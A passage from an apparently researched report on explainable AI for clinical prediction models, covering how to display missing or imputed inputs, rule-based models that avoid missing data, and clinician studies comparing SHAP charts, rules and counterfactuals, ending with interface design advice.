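| Breathing | Fast, 10 minutes ago | Fast, 10 minutes ago |
| Lactate | **Missing, normal value assumed** | **High, 26 hours ago, out of date** |
| Oxygen treatment | Yes, current | Yes, current |

A display with only ticks and crosses might miss the second problem. If the software checks for missing values after filling them in, lactate gets a tick because it already has a value. Developers therefore have to build the display from the original record, not from the filled-in data they feed into the model.

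Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019), in *The challenge of imputation in explainable artificial intelligence models*, warn that acting on explanations of imputed data may lead to unsafe outcomes. A doctor relying on the carried-forward lactate, for example, could treat a problem the patient had yesterday but no longer has. However, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of machine learning models under missing data*, report that letting XGBoost handle missing values itself can make explanations substantially worse than imputing them beforehand.

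In a 2018 paper for a workshop on explainable systems, Lim and colleagues proposed two changes to the importance chart. One is to show each score as a spread of possible values, using a violin plot, which is widest where the values are most likely. The software calculates the spread by trying many plausible values for the missing input.

For the toy patient, there is a 60% chance that lactate is high and scores 20, and a 40% chance that it is normal and scores 0. A nurse has just measured the patient's breathing, but its score is also uncertain because the two signs interact. Breathing scores 20 if lactate is high and 10 if lactate is normal. A display that flags only lactate would not show the uncertainty in breathing's score.

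The other proposal is to shrink or hide the scores of imputed features. It changes how LIME fits its linear model, by minimising

error + λ₁ Σ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σ εⱼ² βⱼ²

- The error is the mismatch between the linear model and the real one for similar patients.
- βⱼ is the linear model's coefficient for feature j, and εⱼ is the uncertainty in that feature's value.
- λ₁ controls the usual penalty for complexity, and λ₂ controls the new penalty for relying on uncertain features.

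A precisely measured feature has an ε near zero, so the new penalty barely affects it. An imputed lactate value has a large ε, so the penalty shrinks its coefficient, and some of its importance may shift to other features.

Playing down a missing input seems risky for a clinician who wants to check a prediction. If the software carried yesterday's lactate forward, that value is why the toy patient's risk is 50% rather than 20%. A chart that plays down lactate hides the weakest part of the prediction, unless the display also clearly marks it as missing. Lim and colleagues reasoned that clinicians tend to ignore uncertain data anyway. Their paper contains only a plan to test both designs on clinicians diagnosing an overactive parathyroid gland.

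### How much a gap matters

The biggest weakness of a plain available-input display is that every cross marking a missing input looks equally important. The software can fix this fairly easily by running the model with different values for each missing input to see how much the output changes.

| Known signs | Missing input | Possible risk | Could the alert change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing, on oxygen | Lactate | 20% or 50% | Yes |
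| Normal breathing, on oxygen | Lactate | 10% or 20% | No |
| Fast breathing, high lactate | Oxygen treatment | 45% or 50% | No |

The first patient needs a lactate test before anyone relies on the lack of an alert, but no lactate result could trigger an alert for the second. A population importance score would not distinguish these two patients, but a short message beside the cross would: "Lactate missing. Risk 20% if normal, 50% if high."

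When a measurement such as lactate is missing, the software can draw many plausible values given the patient's other data, run the model on each, and show the range that contains most of the resulting risks. This is better than using the lowest and highest lactate ever recorded, which would make almost every missing value look alarming. MICE can supply the plausible values because it can fill in the record several times with different estimates. If several inputs are missing, the software should fill them in together, since features such as lactate and bicarbonate are correlated.

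The range is also less misleading than a single average. The toy patient's 38% is a weighted average of 20% and 50%, and the model would not predict 38% once the lactate result came back.

These ranges depend on the method that generates the plausible values. If the method was trained on patients whose doctors ordered the test, it may overestimate the values for patients whose doctors didn't. The ranges also cover only the uncertainty from missing inputs, and the model can still be wrong about a patient whose record is complete.

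### How clinicians deal with missing values

In *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) surveyed clinicians at 29 French trauma centres, where decisions often can't wait for laboratory results. The survey described an invented patient who might be in haemorrhagic shock, a dangerous loss of circulation caused by bleeding, with one of the patient's values missing. Respondents saw predictions from a scoring table, a logistic regression and a decision tree.

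The survey first asked clinicians what they do when a value is missing from the scores they already use. Many estimate a plausible value from the patient's condition and history. Some calculate part of the score or skip it entirely. One suggested using another clotting test when the usual one is unavailable, which is effectively a surrogate split. Others assume the worst value, which is cautious but in the toy model would trigger an alert for every patient with fast breathing and no lactate result.

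Almost all of the 23 respondents who answered this part said that seeing the average haemoglobin (the protein in blood that carries oxygen) made no difference to their decision. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." When the software replaced the missing value with zero, most said they would ignore that feature. That is reasonable, but the model still uses the zero to calculate the risk figure.

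One respondent wanted the software to mark any imputed value clearly, and preferably show its uncertainty, so that clinicians could compare the predictions with and without that value. Another suggested offering several possible values to choose from. Both requests resemble the range described above.

Stempfle and colleagues conclude that clinicians prefer models that handle missing values without imputation, but the responses were more mixed. Filling in the average was one of the two most popular choices for scoring tables and decision trees, despite complaints about it. The other was surrogate splits, which some respondents also chose for linear models, although the method has no sound basis for either scoring tables or linear models. Some of these respondents probably didn't fully understand the options. Fewer than 10% of the choices were for complex methods such as MICE, although medical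 researchers often use it.

Only 55 of the 214 clinicians responded, and 20 finished the survey. Their answers are more useful as a list of what clinicians might want from a display than as a measure of how many want each item.

### Models that depend less on missing data

Developers can also train a model to avoid inputs that are often missing. *MINTY* (Stempfle and Johansson, 2023) describes rule models that do this by joining conditions with "or". A rule such as "lactate is high or bicarbonate is low" is true if either result is abnormal, even when the other is missing. The model adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each true rule, like a scoring table.

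The example is an invented patient, Anna. The model predicts how much her score on a memory and thinking test will change over two years, and a higher score means worse performance.

| Rule | Anna's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Short cognitive test score of 26 or less, or Alzheimer's diagnosis | Score 24, no diagnosis | +4 |
| Tau protein of 191 or less, or a related protein of 17 or less | Tau 170, other protein missing | −5.2 |
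| Married | Missing | 0 |

The total is −1.2, a slight improvement. The missing protein doesn't matter, because Anna's tau result already makes the second rule true. The software counts her missing marital status as "no", but if she is married, the total becomes +1.8 and the model predicts a decline. A tick-and-cross display would show two crosses for Anna, but only the missing marital status could change her result.

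An "or" rule can be settled despite a missing input only if another input makes it true. For example, if lactate is missing and bicarbonate is low, the lactate-or-bicarbonate rule is true. But if bicarbonate is normal, the rule is undecided, and the software still has to use an assumption about lactate.

The training method searches for rules that make the following quantity small, averaged over the training patients:

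(prediction − outcome)² + Σ (γρ + λ) |β|

- The sum runs over all the rules in the model, and β is the number of points a rule adds or subtracts.
- ρ is 1 if missing data leave the rule undecided for that patient, and 0 otherwise.
- γ sets the penalty for undecided rules.
- λ sets the penalty for having many rules or long ones.

Stempfle and Johansson also measured reliance, the share of patients whose prediction requires a value that is missing. They tested the method on data from an Alzheimer's study with naturally occurring missing values. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

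| Model | Accuracy (R²) | Reliance on missing values |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.58 | 55% |
| MINTY, no penalty | 0.64 | 40% |
| MINTY, small penalty | 0.63 | 28% |
| MINTY, very large penalty | 0.62 | 0% |

Avoiding missing data barely reduced accuracy in this case, partly because staff had recorded age, sex and cognitive test scores for everyone. It can reduce accuracy much more elsewhere. In a dataset on life expectancy, the researchers deleted 10% of the values at random, so no input was always present. With the largest penalty, the model had no rules left and R² fell to 0. XGBoost was also more accurate than every version of MINTY on that dataset.

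Reliance would be useful in an available-input display, even for other kinds of model. In the toy model's rule list, a patient with normal breathing stops at the first rule, so the software never checks lactate. The display could show "No missing value affected this alert decision", so a clinician needn't worry about a cross that makes no difference. But reliance doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it can't replace the range of possible risks.

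### Experiments on showing uncertain inputs

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), which shares two authors with the workshop paper, later tested a version of that paper's ideas on a different task. Online workers acted as wine inspectors and decided whether each wine was good enough to sell. A model rated the wine from five chemical measurements, two of which were uncertain. The analysis covered 131 people, each of whom used two of five displays for 15 wines apiece.

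In a pilot, many people had trouble reading violin plots, so the researchers replaced them with plus-or-minus figures. Showing the uncertainty of each importance score slowed decisions from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and did not make people trust the system more. Shrinking the uncertain scores raised trust without slowing people down significantly. Wang and colleagues also report that shrinking the scores improved decisions.

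That may not hold in a hospital. The model's prediction fell on the correct side of the accept-or-reject threshold for every wine in the experiment, so anything that made people follow it more closely was likely to help them. If a bad guess about a patient's lactate led to a wrong prediction, the extra trust could do harm. The experiment also used imprecise measurements, which are a milder problem than missing ones.

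In an interview from the same project, one participant thought that a wine's low vinegar taint should have raised its rating, but the model gave the taint a score of −0.1. The display showed an uncertainty of 1.0, so she raised her own estimate by a full point. She had used the uncertainty to support what she already believed. A doctor who disagrees with an alert could use a missing test in the same way.

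Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations*, studied six ways of showing imputed values in scatterplots, a task even further removed from clinical practice. No published experiment seems to compare clinicians' decisions with and without an available-input display. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant missing, old and mistyped results in simulated cases and count how many the clinicians catch.

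## Which explanations do clinicians understand and prefer?

Few studies have let clinicians compare an available-input display with feature importance and rule-based explanations. Jung and colleagues included all three in a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care.

The team sketched 17 types of explanation and asked future users in a questionnaire which they wanted. Users picked five. The system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values went on the main screen, beside the recommendation. The available-input display, feature importance and the rule went on a second screen, which staff could open for more detail. The team drew two or three versions of each explanation.

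| Explanation | Versions | Doctors chose | Nurses chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available input | A: a tick or cross for each input; B: adds the values; C: adds the time of each measurement | C | A |
| Feature importance | A: bar chart of the top seven features; B: bar chart of all features; C: coloured table of importance over past recommendations | A | A |
| Rule | A: an if-then sentence; B: a decision tree | A | Did not see it |

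Four doctors and four nurses viewed the screens in separate group sessions, partly to keep the doctors from influencing the nurses. Each group discussed an explanation, answered questions about it together and chose a version. Each person then rated how easy that version was to understand, how well it suited everyday clinical work and how appealing it looked.

The doctors rated the available-input display well on all three counts. They wanted the most detailed version but thought that doctors, not the system, should decide whether a value was out of date. The nurses chose the version with only ticks and crosses, and some found even that too full. "Keep it simple," one wrote. The nurses answered every question about the display correctly, yet most were neutral or negative about how easy it was to understand. Perhaps they meant that it took too long to read, not that they couldn't follow it.

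Most of the doctors strongly agreed that feature importance was clear, appealing and suitable. The nurses mostly agreed that it was clear and appealing, but doubted that nursing staff would use it in daily work.

Three of the four doctors called the rule easy to understand and nicely presented, and the fourth gave no answer. All four said it was unsuitable for clinical practice and asked the team to remove it. They thought it would make the system look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff might learn unvalidated rules from it. A note explaining that the rules were approximate would take up even more of the screen. Three of the doctors mentioned "false security" or something very close to it. After this feedback, the researchers did not show the rule to the nurses, so the nurses' opinion of it is unknown.

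The doctors had taken part in earlier stages of the project, while the nurses were new to it. The team gave the nurses a longer introduction and adjusted the mock-ups between the two sessions. The participants saw no patient cases, and a language model had made up the values on the screens. Because the study included only eight people from one hospital, it is more useful for understanding the reasons they gave than for estimating how many people would share them.

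### How far ahead is feature importance?

Brown and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using software-generated explanations for their deterioration model. They left out available-input displays and included counterfactuals, which showed how a patient's measurements would have to change to take the patient out of the top 5% of risk. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American university hospitals completed the survey, which took 48 minutes on average.

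Each participant assessed five synthetic patients. They first looked at a table of measurements and listed the five features that best indicated a high risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each one, they could revise their list. They also rated their agreement with statements about the explanation from −2 to +2, where 1 meant "I agree somewhat". At the end of the survey, they rated each type of explanation in general.

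| Measure | When | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised trust in the predictions | Each case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | End | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Raised understanding of the model | Each case | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| | End | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Participant understood the explanation | Each case | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | End | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Features re-ranked | Each case | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
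| Influenced which features seemed important | End | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Feature importance has the highest score in every row, but by a small margin. In the case-by-case ratings, its lead was statistically significant on every measure and was about a fifth of a point on a scale that spans four points. Clinicians re-ranked fewer than one feature on average, whichever explanation they saw.

In the closing questionnaire, feature importance still had a significant lead only in influence. Its other leads had mostly not shrunk, as the rows on trust show, but participants rated each explanation type once instead of five times, so there was less data to separate a real difference from chance. The lead did shrink for how well participants understood the explanation itself, where rules almost caught up. Everyone had read five rules by then, so practice may have helped.

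Written comments were more lopsided, with 15 of 24 positive for feature importance, 5 of 25 for rules and 4 of 23 for counterfactuals. Even so, 18 of the 39 participants wanted several types of explanation together, and 13 of those 18 included rules.

The survey's design probably explains some of the lead. Participants had to rank features, which an importance chart already does, while a rule gives its conditions no order. The charts also showed more features. They included the five highest-scoring ones plus any others that appeared in the rule or the counterfactual, whereas the rules averaged about four conditions. Format seems a less likely reason. The charts had graphs of the patient's measurements and the rules were plain text, but the counterfactuals also had graphs and did no better than the rules on most measures.

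A more serious limit is that all five patients were at high risk. The researchers told participants that the model had flagged each patient, and an expert clinician had checked beforehand that the cases looked high-risk. An explanation that raises trust in these predictions does no harm, but the survey could not show whether the same chart would also raise trust in a false alarm.

Feature importance had a larger lead in two smaller studies. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to predict whether a heart failure patient is about to decompensate, meaning the failing heart can no longer keep up and the patient quickly gets worse. All of them saw the same patient, with a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule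 from Anchors, the method that searches for a few sufficient conditions. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the rule last. Several said that a bar chart was quicker to take in than text or numbers.

In Pavia, Bergomi and colleagues asked five infectious disease specialists and five emergency physicians about ten real Covid-19 patients each. A model had predicted whether each patient needed hospital care or could go home. The clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from AraucanaXAI and the output of a separate Bayesian network. A Bayesian network links features through probabilities in a diagram, and researchers usually class it as interpretable.

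The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72% of their cases. The emergency physicians preferred it for 44% and the tree for 36%. Clinicians with at least ten years' experience were almost evenly split, with 48% for SHAP and 44% for the tree. Experts class the Bayesian network as interpretable, and it was the only one of the three that needed no separate explanation method, but clinicians rated it lowest for both understandability and usefulness in making a decision. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video did not explain it well enough.

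Individual clinicians' ratings varied a lot around these averages. For each patient, two clinicians, one from each specialty, independently rated the explanations. None of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement on any of the three explanations.

### Can clinicians read the charts they prefer?

A review of hospital research is less favourable to SHAP. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies from 2020 to 2024 in which hospital staff gave their views of such systems, most of them still in development. Staff found SHAP plots and other visualisations difficult to interpret, and preferred simple plots with a few high-level facts. In one study, a clinician in a children's intensive care unit imagined reading the display at three in the morning and described "some of the mental gymnastics you'd have to do".

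One likely reason for the conflict is that researchers in the favourable studies first taught participants to read the charts. Haas and colleagues' interviewers briefly explained each format before asking about it, but seven of the 15 interviewees still showed some confusion about what the SHAP values meant. One cardiologist with 25 years' experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation cleared this up. The clinicians in Pavia watched a training video, and Brown and colleagues' participants saw a description and an example of each type. A doctor who first sees a chart at work may get no such instruction.

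Complexity probably matters too. The cardiologists' chart had seven bars, one for each blood measurement, and the doctors in Dresden also chose the chart with seven. Thirty of Brown and colleagues' 39 participants preferred to see only the top few features. "SHAP" can refer to anything from a seven-bar chart to a dense plot of thousands of patients, so clinicians can like one SHAP display and be unable to read another.

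These studies also measured understanding in a fairly limited way. The groups in Dresden had to find information on the screen, and the participants in the American survey and in Pavia rated their own understanding. None of the researchers checked whether clinicians knew that the scores depend on a reference patient, or that a long bar for oxygen treatment is no reason to stop the oxygen, so clinicians who found a chart clear could still make either mistake.

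Some clinicians are suspicious of feature importance charts because they are so easy to read. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, surgery and oncology, and showed them a toy example with feature importance, a counterfactual and a set of rules. The clinicians tended to prefer feature importance because they could grasp it at a glance, and two said they already knew it from elsewhere. But one asked, "is it really then that simple?" Another said that for complex decisions it was almost "not believable".

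Röber and colleagues warn that a simple chart may give inexperienced users a false sense that they understand the model, especially when it confirms what they already think. They also warn that experienced users may dismiss the chart because they know that the real reasons must be more complicated. The Dresden doctors raised much the same concern about false understanding when they objected to rules. None of them is on record as raising it against the bar chart, perhaps because a row of bars sounds less like the system's complete reasoning than an if-then sentence does.

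### Why rules do well in some studies and badly in others

The word "rule" covers rather different things in these studies.

| Study | What the rule was | What the system did | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues | The model itself, a set of short weighted rules | Toy example | Liked for resembling clinical reasoning, with doubts about long sets |
| Bergomi and colleagues | A tree that imitates the model for similar patients | Chose hospital or home | Close to SHAP among experienced clinicians |
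| Brown and colleagues | A sufficient condition with two to six parts | Predicted deterioration | Understood, but few positive comments |
| Haas and colleagues | A sufficient condition with two parts | Predicted worsening heart failure | Ranked last by 10 of 15 |
| Jung and colleagues | A mocked-up approximation | Recommended ventilator settings | All four doctors wanted it removed |

The best and worst receptions may reflect whether the rules were the model itself or only an approximation of it. The Dutch clinicians saw rules that produced the prediction, and they said that knowing the mechanism made the output more believable and gave them something concrete on which to base a decision. The doctors in Dresden saw rules that only approximated the recommendation, and two of their three objections came directly from that. The third, that staff might learn unvalidated rules, would apply to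 both kinds.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the tree in Pavia was also an approximation. The decision there was between hospital and home, which suits a flowchart. An emergency physician who talked through the cases aloud said the trees resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors have in their heads. A ventilator has several settings that staff adjust together, such as the volume and rate of breaths, and most can take many values. A short rule can cover very little of that, so the doctors in Dresden had good reason to find it too simple.

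The reader's expertise also matters. Ten of Haas and colleagues' interviewees thought the rule, which mentioned only two blood values, was too simple or added little. The internist said, "I already knew that." Another complained that it reduced the patient to two laboratory values. Four objected that the rule gave only a risk "between 67% and 100%", which is no help in deciding which of two patients to call first.

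The complaint about two laboratory values is partly based on a misreading. The rule gives a sufficient condition, which does not imply that the model ignored the other five measurements. A rule that short is a good result by the standards of Anchors, but the cardiologists were judging it as a summary of the patient, and it included too little information for that.

Brown and colleagues' participants seem to have read rules in a similar way. Of 38 participants, 32 said they preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full rule. But if a developer simply cut conditions from the rule, the remaining ones would no longer be sufficient, as would happen to the toy model's alert rule without its lactate condition. Clinicians would then see a rule that was easier to read but no longer true. To show fewer conditions safely, the developer would have to search for a shorter rule and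 accept more exceptions.

Wording could solve some of these problems. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) designed explanations for a system that helps paediatricians with diagnosis. They first gave six experienced Dutch paediatricians an invented case of a seven-year-old girl with ADHD symptoms. The paediatricians rated the importance of 20 pieces of information in seven situations, such as explaining a diagnosis to a parent who disagrees or receiving an explanation from a system that disagrees with them. They also said what they would want to ask the system.

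In one of the resulting designs, the doctor picks another diagnosis and the system gives a rule for why it suggested the first one instead. This explanation is narrower than a rule that seems to describe the whole model. The display also prints the patient's own value beside each threshold in the rule, so the doctor can see whether the patient passed it by a little or a lot. This would partly address the complaint about thresholds.

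The cardiologists and the doctors in Dresden disagree about who should see rules. Eleven of Haas and colleagues' 15 interviewees said something positive about the usefulness of a short rule, one more than for SHAP, and two ranked it first. Some interviewees thought it would suit a general practitioner or a doctor outside their own specialty. The doctors in Dresden worried most about these readers, because people who don't know a field can't tell a medical fact from a quirk of the model.

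The Dresden doctors have the stronger case, and their worry may apply to experts too. One cardiologist with 30 years' experience liked the rule because it gave "cut-offs I can keep at hand". The explanation software produced those cut-offs, and nobody had tested them as clinical thresholds, though four interviewees wondered where they came from. Haas and colleagues had trained the model on only 173 sets of measurements and say it is not good enough for clinical use.

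### Nurses and physicians

In Dresden, nurses wanted less detail than doctors did. In the American survey, nurses considered explanations less important than physicians did, though they were not against them. Nurses' average rating was 1.0 both before and after seeing the cases, while physicians' rose from 1.50 to 1.89, out of a maximum of 2.

Both papers attribute this to the different work nurses and physicians do. Nurses in intensive care check patients often and make quick adjustments, and many of their responses follow a protocol. If an alert requires a nurse to repeat the observations and call a doctor, the nurse will do that whichever feature caused the alert. Physicians have to work out what is wrong and choose a treatment, and a list of influential features may give them somewhere to start. Both papers cite earlier research by Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser in a children's intensive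 care unit, where nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

The nurses' other requests in Dresden fit this account. They approved of the main screen, with its certainty figure and its warning about unusual inputs. They wanted a click on the warning to take them straight to the raw values, and they wanted to be able to correct a wrong value by hand. The doctors did not ask for that. The nurses therefore found information about the model's inputs useful when an input was wrong, but objected to reading a long list when everything was in order.

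The gap between the professions may have other causes. In Dresden, only the doctors had worked on the project, so the effect of profession is hard to separate from that of experience with the project. In the American survey, it is hard to separate from the effect of hospital, because 16 of the 21 nurses worked in Wisconsin and 10 of the 17 physicians in Chicago. Brown and colleagues adjusted for hospital, age and other factors and found no significant effect of profession on trust, understanding or how many features people re-ranked, but with 39 participants they could have missed a moderate difference. Haas and colleagues interviewed only two nurses, too few for a comparison.

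Physicians also differ among themselves. The two specialties in Pavia differed more in their liking for SHAP (72% and 44%) than the two professions did on most measures in the American survey. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that emergency physicians need to decide quickly, while infectious disease specialists weigh more factors over a longer time. A hospital that designed one screen for doctors and another for nurses would still not know what many individuals prefer.

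Clinicians agree more about certainty. Both doctors and nurses in Dresden wanted to see how sure the system was, as did clinicians in the Dutch interviews. About half of the Dutch clinicians also asked, unprompted, about the model's background, such as which patients it had learned from and how its developers had tested it. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues first expressed certainty as a percentage, but found that this could confuse people. A user might take 50% for a random guess, or assume that a diagnosis with less than 50% must be less likely than some other one. The team switched to five levels described in everyday words.

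### Liking an explanation and judging a prediction

The study in Pavia also recorded whether clinicians agreed with the predictions. Each clinician saw five patients for whom the model had been right and then five for whom it had been wrong. They knew that some of the predictions were wrong, but not which ones. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions.

The average clinician agreed with 86% of the predictions, or 8.6 out of ten. Only five of the ten were correct, so the average clinician accepted at least 3.6 of the five incorrect ones.

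Clinicians' earlier comments about AI did not reliably indicate how often they would agree with its predictions. The two who had expressed scepticism agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%. Agreement also tended to rise with years of experience, but with ten people any such pattern could easily be chance.

Bergomi and colleagues interpret the 86% as a sign of over-reliance, meaning that clinicians follow the system when it is wrong. They may be right, but there are other possible reasons. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Many of these patients may have been borderline, and a reasonable doctor could have agreed with the model. The five correct predictions always came first, which gave clinicians time to build confidence in the system. The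 researchers chose that order so that early mistakes would not put people off the explanations.

The figure also doesn't show that the explanations were to blame, because clinicians gave their opinion of each prediction only after seeing all three, and nobody judged the patients without any. SHAP might have made clinicians more credulous and the tree less so, or neither might have had any effect. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading a tree may encourage critical thinking, but both of these clinicians still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

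People may also prefer an explanation because it agrees with them. Ten of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed said the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. The top bar was NT-proBNP, a substance that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain, and one cardiologist said they would have guessed it. Van Dort and colleagues found that hospital staff mainly use explanations to validate the system's output. However, a familiar feature at the top of the chart only weakly validates the prediction, which can still be wrong.

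Preferences can help a developer predict which screens staff are likely to open and which will annoy them. The nurses in Dresden would probably have ignored the second screen, which is useful to know before building it. To measure how an explanation affects a clinician's judgment, researchers need to record the decision before and after the clinician sees the explanation, as Bergomi and colleagues recommend for future studies. These studies also need to include patients for whom the model is clearly wrong.

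## How should the explanations be presented on the screen?

A developer who has chosen a feature importance chart still has to decide how many bars to draw, how to label them and what to put beside them. In *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces*, Jung, Schuler and colleagues (2025) condensed 240 design recommendations from 47 articles to 64. They concluded that none was specific enough to implement directly in a clinical system. Most are more like reminders, for example to consider whether users should be able to open further detail.

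One reason is that the reviewers chose broad wording where the articles disagreed. The evidence is also thin. More than half of the 64 recommendations rest on one or two articles, and only 11 of the 47 articles came from healthcare. The reviewers inferred 153 of the 240 recommendations from what the articles described.

Designers can easily misapply broad advice. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, ran workshops for 14 interface designers. One designer recalled showing feature importance scores to clinicians who wanted to know what evidence supported or contradicted a prediction, but the clinicians had meant published research.

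Three small studies in intensive care give more detail. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020), 21 nurses and physicians at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh viewed five mock-ups of a SHAP display for a model that predicts death in hospital. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a working tool that explains predictions of complications after children's heart surgery. The four clinicians who evaluated it had all helped develop it. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven nurses and resident doctors in Bristol about what they would want from such a system. None of these studies measured whether a design choice improved decisions.

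### How many features to show

Barda and colleagues' model has 146 features, far too many for one chart. A doctor using VBridge to review a prediction for a two-month-old baby limited the list to the five highest-scoring features or groups, and said this helped him focus. Most clinicians in Brown and colleagues' survey also preferred a short list. Nobody seems to have tested whether five features work better than three or ten.

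The bars in a shortened list no longer add up to the whole prediction. If a patient's risk is 40 points above the reference and the top five of 146 features account for 18 of those points, a reader could easily take those five for the full explanation. A last bar labelled "141 other features: +22" would prevent this and show that no short list explains this prediction well.

The developer also has to decide whether to include features that lower the predicted risk. Of the six clinicians who helped design VBridge, four cared only about the features that raised the risk most, and two also wanted to see those that lowered it. For checking a prediction, ranking features by the size of their effect seems better, whether they raise or lower the risk. If someone types a lactate of 1.4 instead of 4.1, the error makes the patient look safer, and a list of only risk-raising features would leave the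 lactate out.

### Grouping by test or organ system

One measurement often becomes several features, such as its average, variability and trend. All participants in Barda and colleagues' study preferred displays that took less effort to process, such as those that put every blood pressure feature under one heading. VBridge also groups features this way, and further divides them into those from before surgery and those from during it. Users can open a group to see its features.

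VBridge scores a group by adding up its members' scores. This works well for the toy patient, whose breathing and lactate score 20 each and whose risk falls by exactly 40 points if both return to normal. But a sum can hide opposing effects. If a patient's current creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) adds 12 points and its recent improvement subtracts 10, the group scores only 2 and drops to the bottom of the list. The software could mark groups in which some members raise the risk and others lower it.

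A doctor in Bristol suggested grouping by organ system, because nearly every problem in intensive care fits into one. The doctor imagined a flag showing that "brain and cardiovascular" problems were delaying a patient's discharge. This matches how clinicians already talk about patients, but some tests don't belong to a single organ. Lactate can rise because of poor circulation or a failing liver, and the model can't identify which. The nurses in Pittsburgh tended to prefer groups by type of assessment, such as laboratory tests and vital signs, which avoids that problem. No study seems to have compared the two arrangements.

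### Names and numbers

One label in the Pittsburgh mock-ups read "Cr change from min > 0.35", which means creatinine has risen by more than 0.35 since its lowest value. Participants suggested "Cr has increased since minimum value" instead. They also wanted to see the exact rise, the current value and the lowest value. The 0.35 threshold came from the software, which sorted each measurement into bands before training the model.

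They preferred risks expressed as percentages rather than odds, but percentages can be ambiguous. In the QCancer experiment by Rago and colleagues, one explanation was that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". This meant 30.8 percentage points, from about 1% to 31.9%. Someone who took it as a relative increase would conclude that the risk without the symptom was about 24%. "Adds 31 percentage points" would be clearer and would not suggest that the estimate is accurate to three decimal places.

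No experiment seems to have tested whether to print the scores, either on the axis or beside the bars. A clinician can see from the bars alone that one is twice as long as another, but needs numbers to tell whether it stands for 20 points or 2. Readers may misunderstand the numbers, though, and one doctor who saw Jung and colleagues' ventilator screens did not know how to interpret an importance percentage. Barda and colleagues' final design lists each feature's contribution in a table below the chart, next to the patient's value for that feature.

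The best compromise is probably to print whole percentage points and name the comparison patient in the title. If the scores are in log-odds, it may be better to leave the numbers out.

### Values, normal ranges and trends

The Pittsburgh participants often used the graphs of raw measurements to investigate suspicious results and find out what was normal for the patient. They also wanted to know what staff had done. For example, a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, means little if staff have sedated and paralysed the patient.

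The risk figure needs context as well. Participants said a 40% risk would worry them more if they knew the baseline was 2%. Several nurses wanted to see how the risk had changed, since a patient whose risk has just risen may need attention sooner than one whose risk has been higher for days.

VBridge connects each score to the measurements behind it. One of its clinicians estimated that finding them by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. The software can also highlight the part of a recording that most affected a feature, such as the trend in pulse. To find that part, it slides a window along the recording, replaces the readings inside the window with a smooth line and recalculates the feature. A large change indicates that the replaced readings had a strong effect on the feature.

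In the baby's case, the doctor first suspected that the heart-lung machine used in surgery had caused lactate to build up, but the graphs showed that lactate had started to rise too early for that. He then noticed a sudden drop in pulse at about 2:30 pm, which he thought was the likely cause. He called the prediction trustworthy even though the highlighted periods mostly covered the time on the heart-lung machine, when a low pulse is expected, and not the earlier drop.

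Cheng and colleagues present this as a success, and the graphs did help the doctor correct his theory. But every child in the dataset had been on a heart-lung machine, so a low pulse during that period is weak evidence that this baby was at unusually high risk. In a second case, a doctor with 20 years' experience changed her mind and accepted a high-risk prediction after seeing two unexpected blood results on the list. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether either child developed complications, so a doctor may have accepted a wrong prediction after seeing the extra information. They acknowledge that looking for evidence after seeing the prediction may encourage confirmation bias.

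Normal ranges help clinicians read unfamiliar features, but developers have to calculate them carefully. VBridge takes its ranges from similar patients who had no complications. According to the paper, it uses the 95% confidence interval of their average, which reflects how precisely the average is estimated, not how much patients vary. Suppose 550 healthy babies have an average pulse of 140 and a standard deviation of 20. The confidence interval is about 138 to 142, but 95% of the babies would have a pulse between roughly 101 and 179. If VBridge works exactly as described, it would flag an ordinary pulse of 145 as high.

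The choice of comparison group also matters. A nurse in Bristol pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is "absolutely abnormal" for some patients. Four of the 12 health professionals Sheng and colleagues interviewed warned that a badly chosen group could introduce bias.

### What to put behind a click

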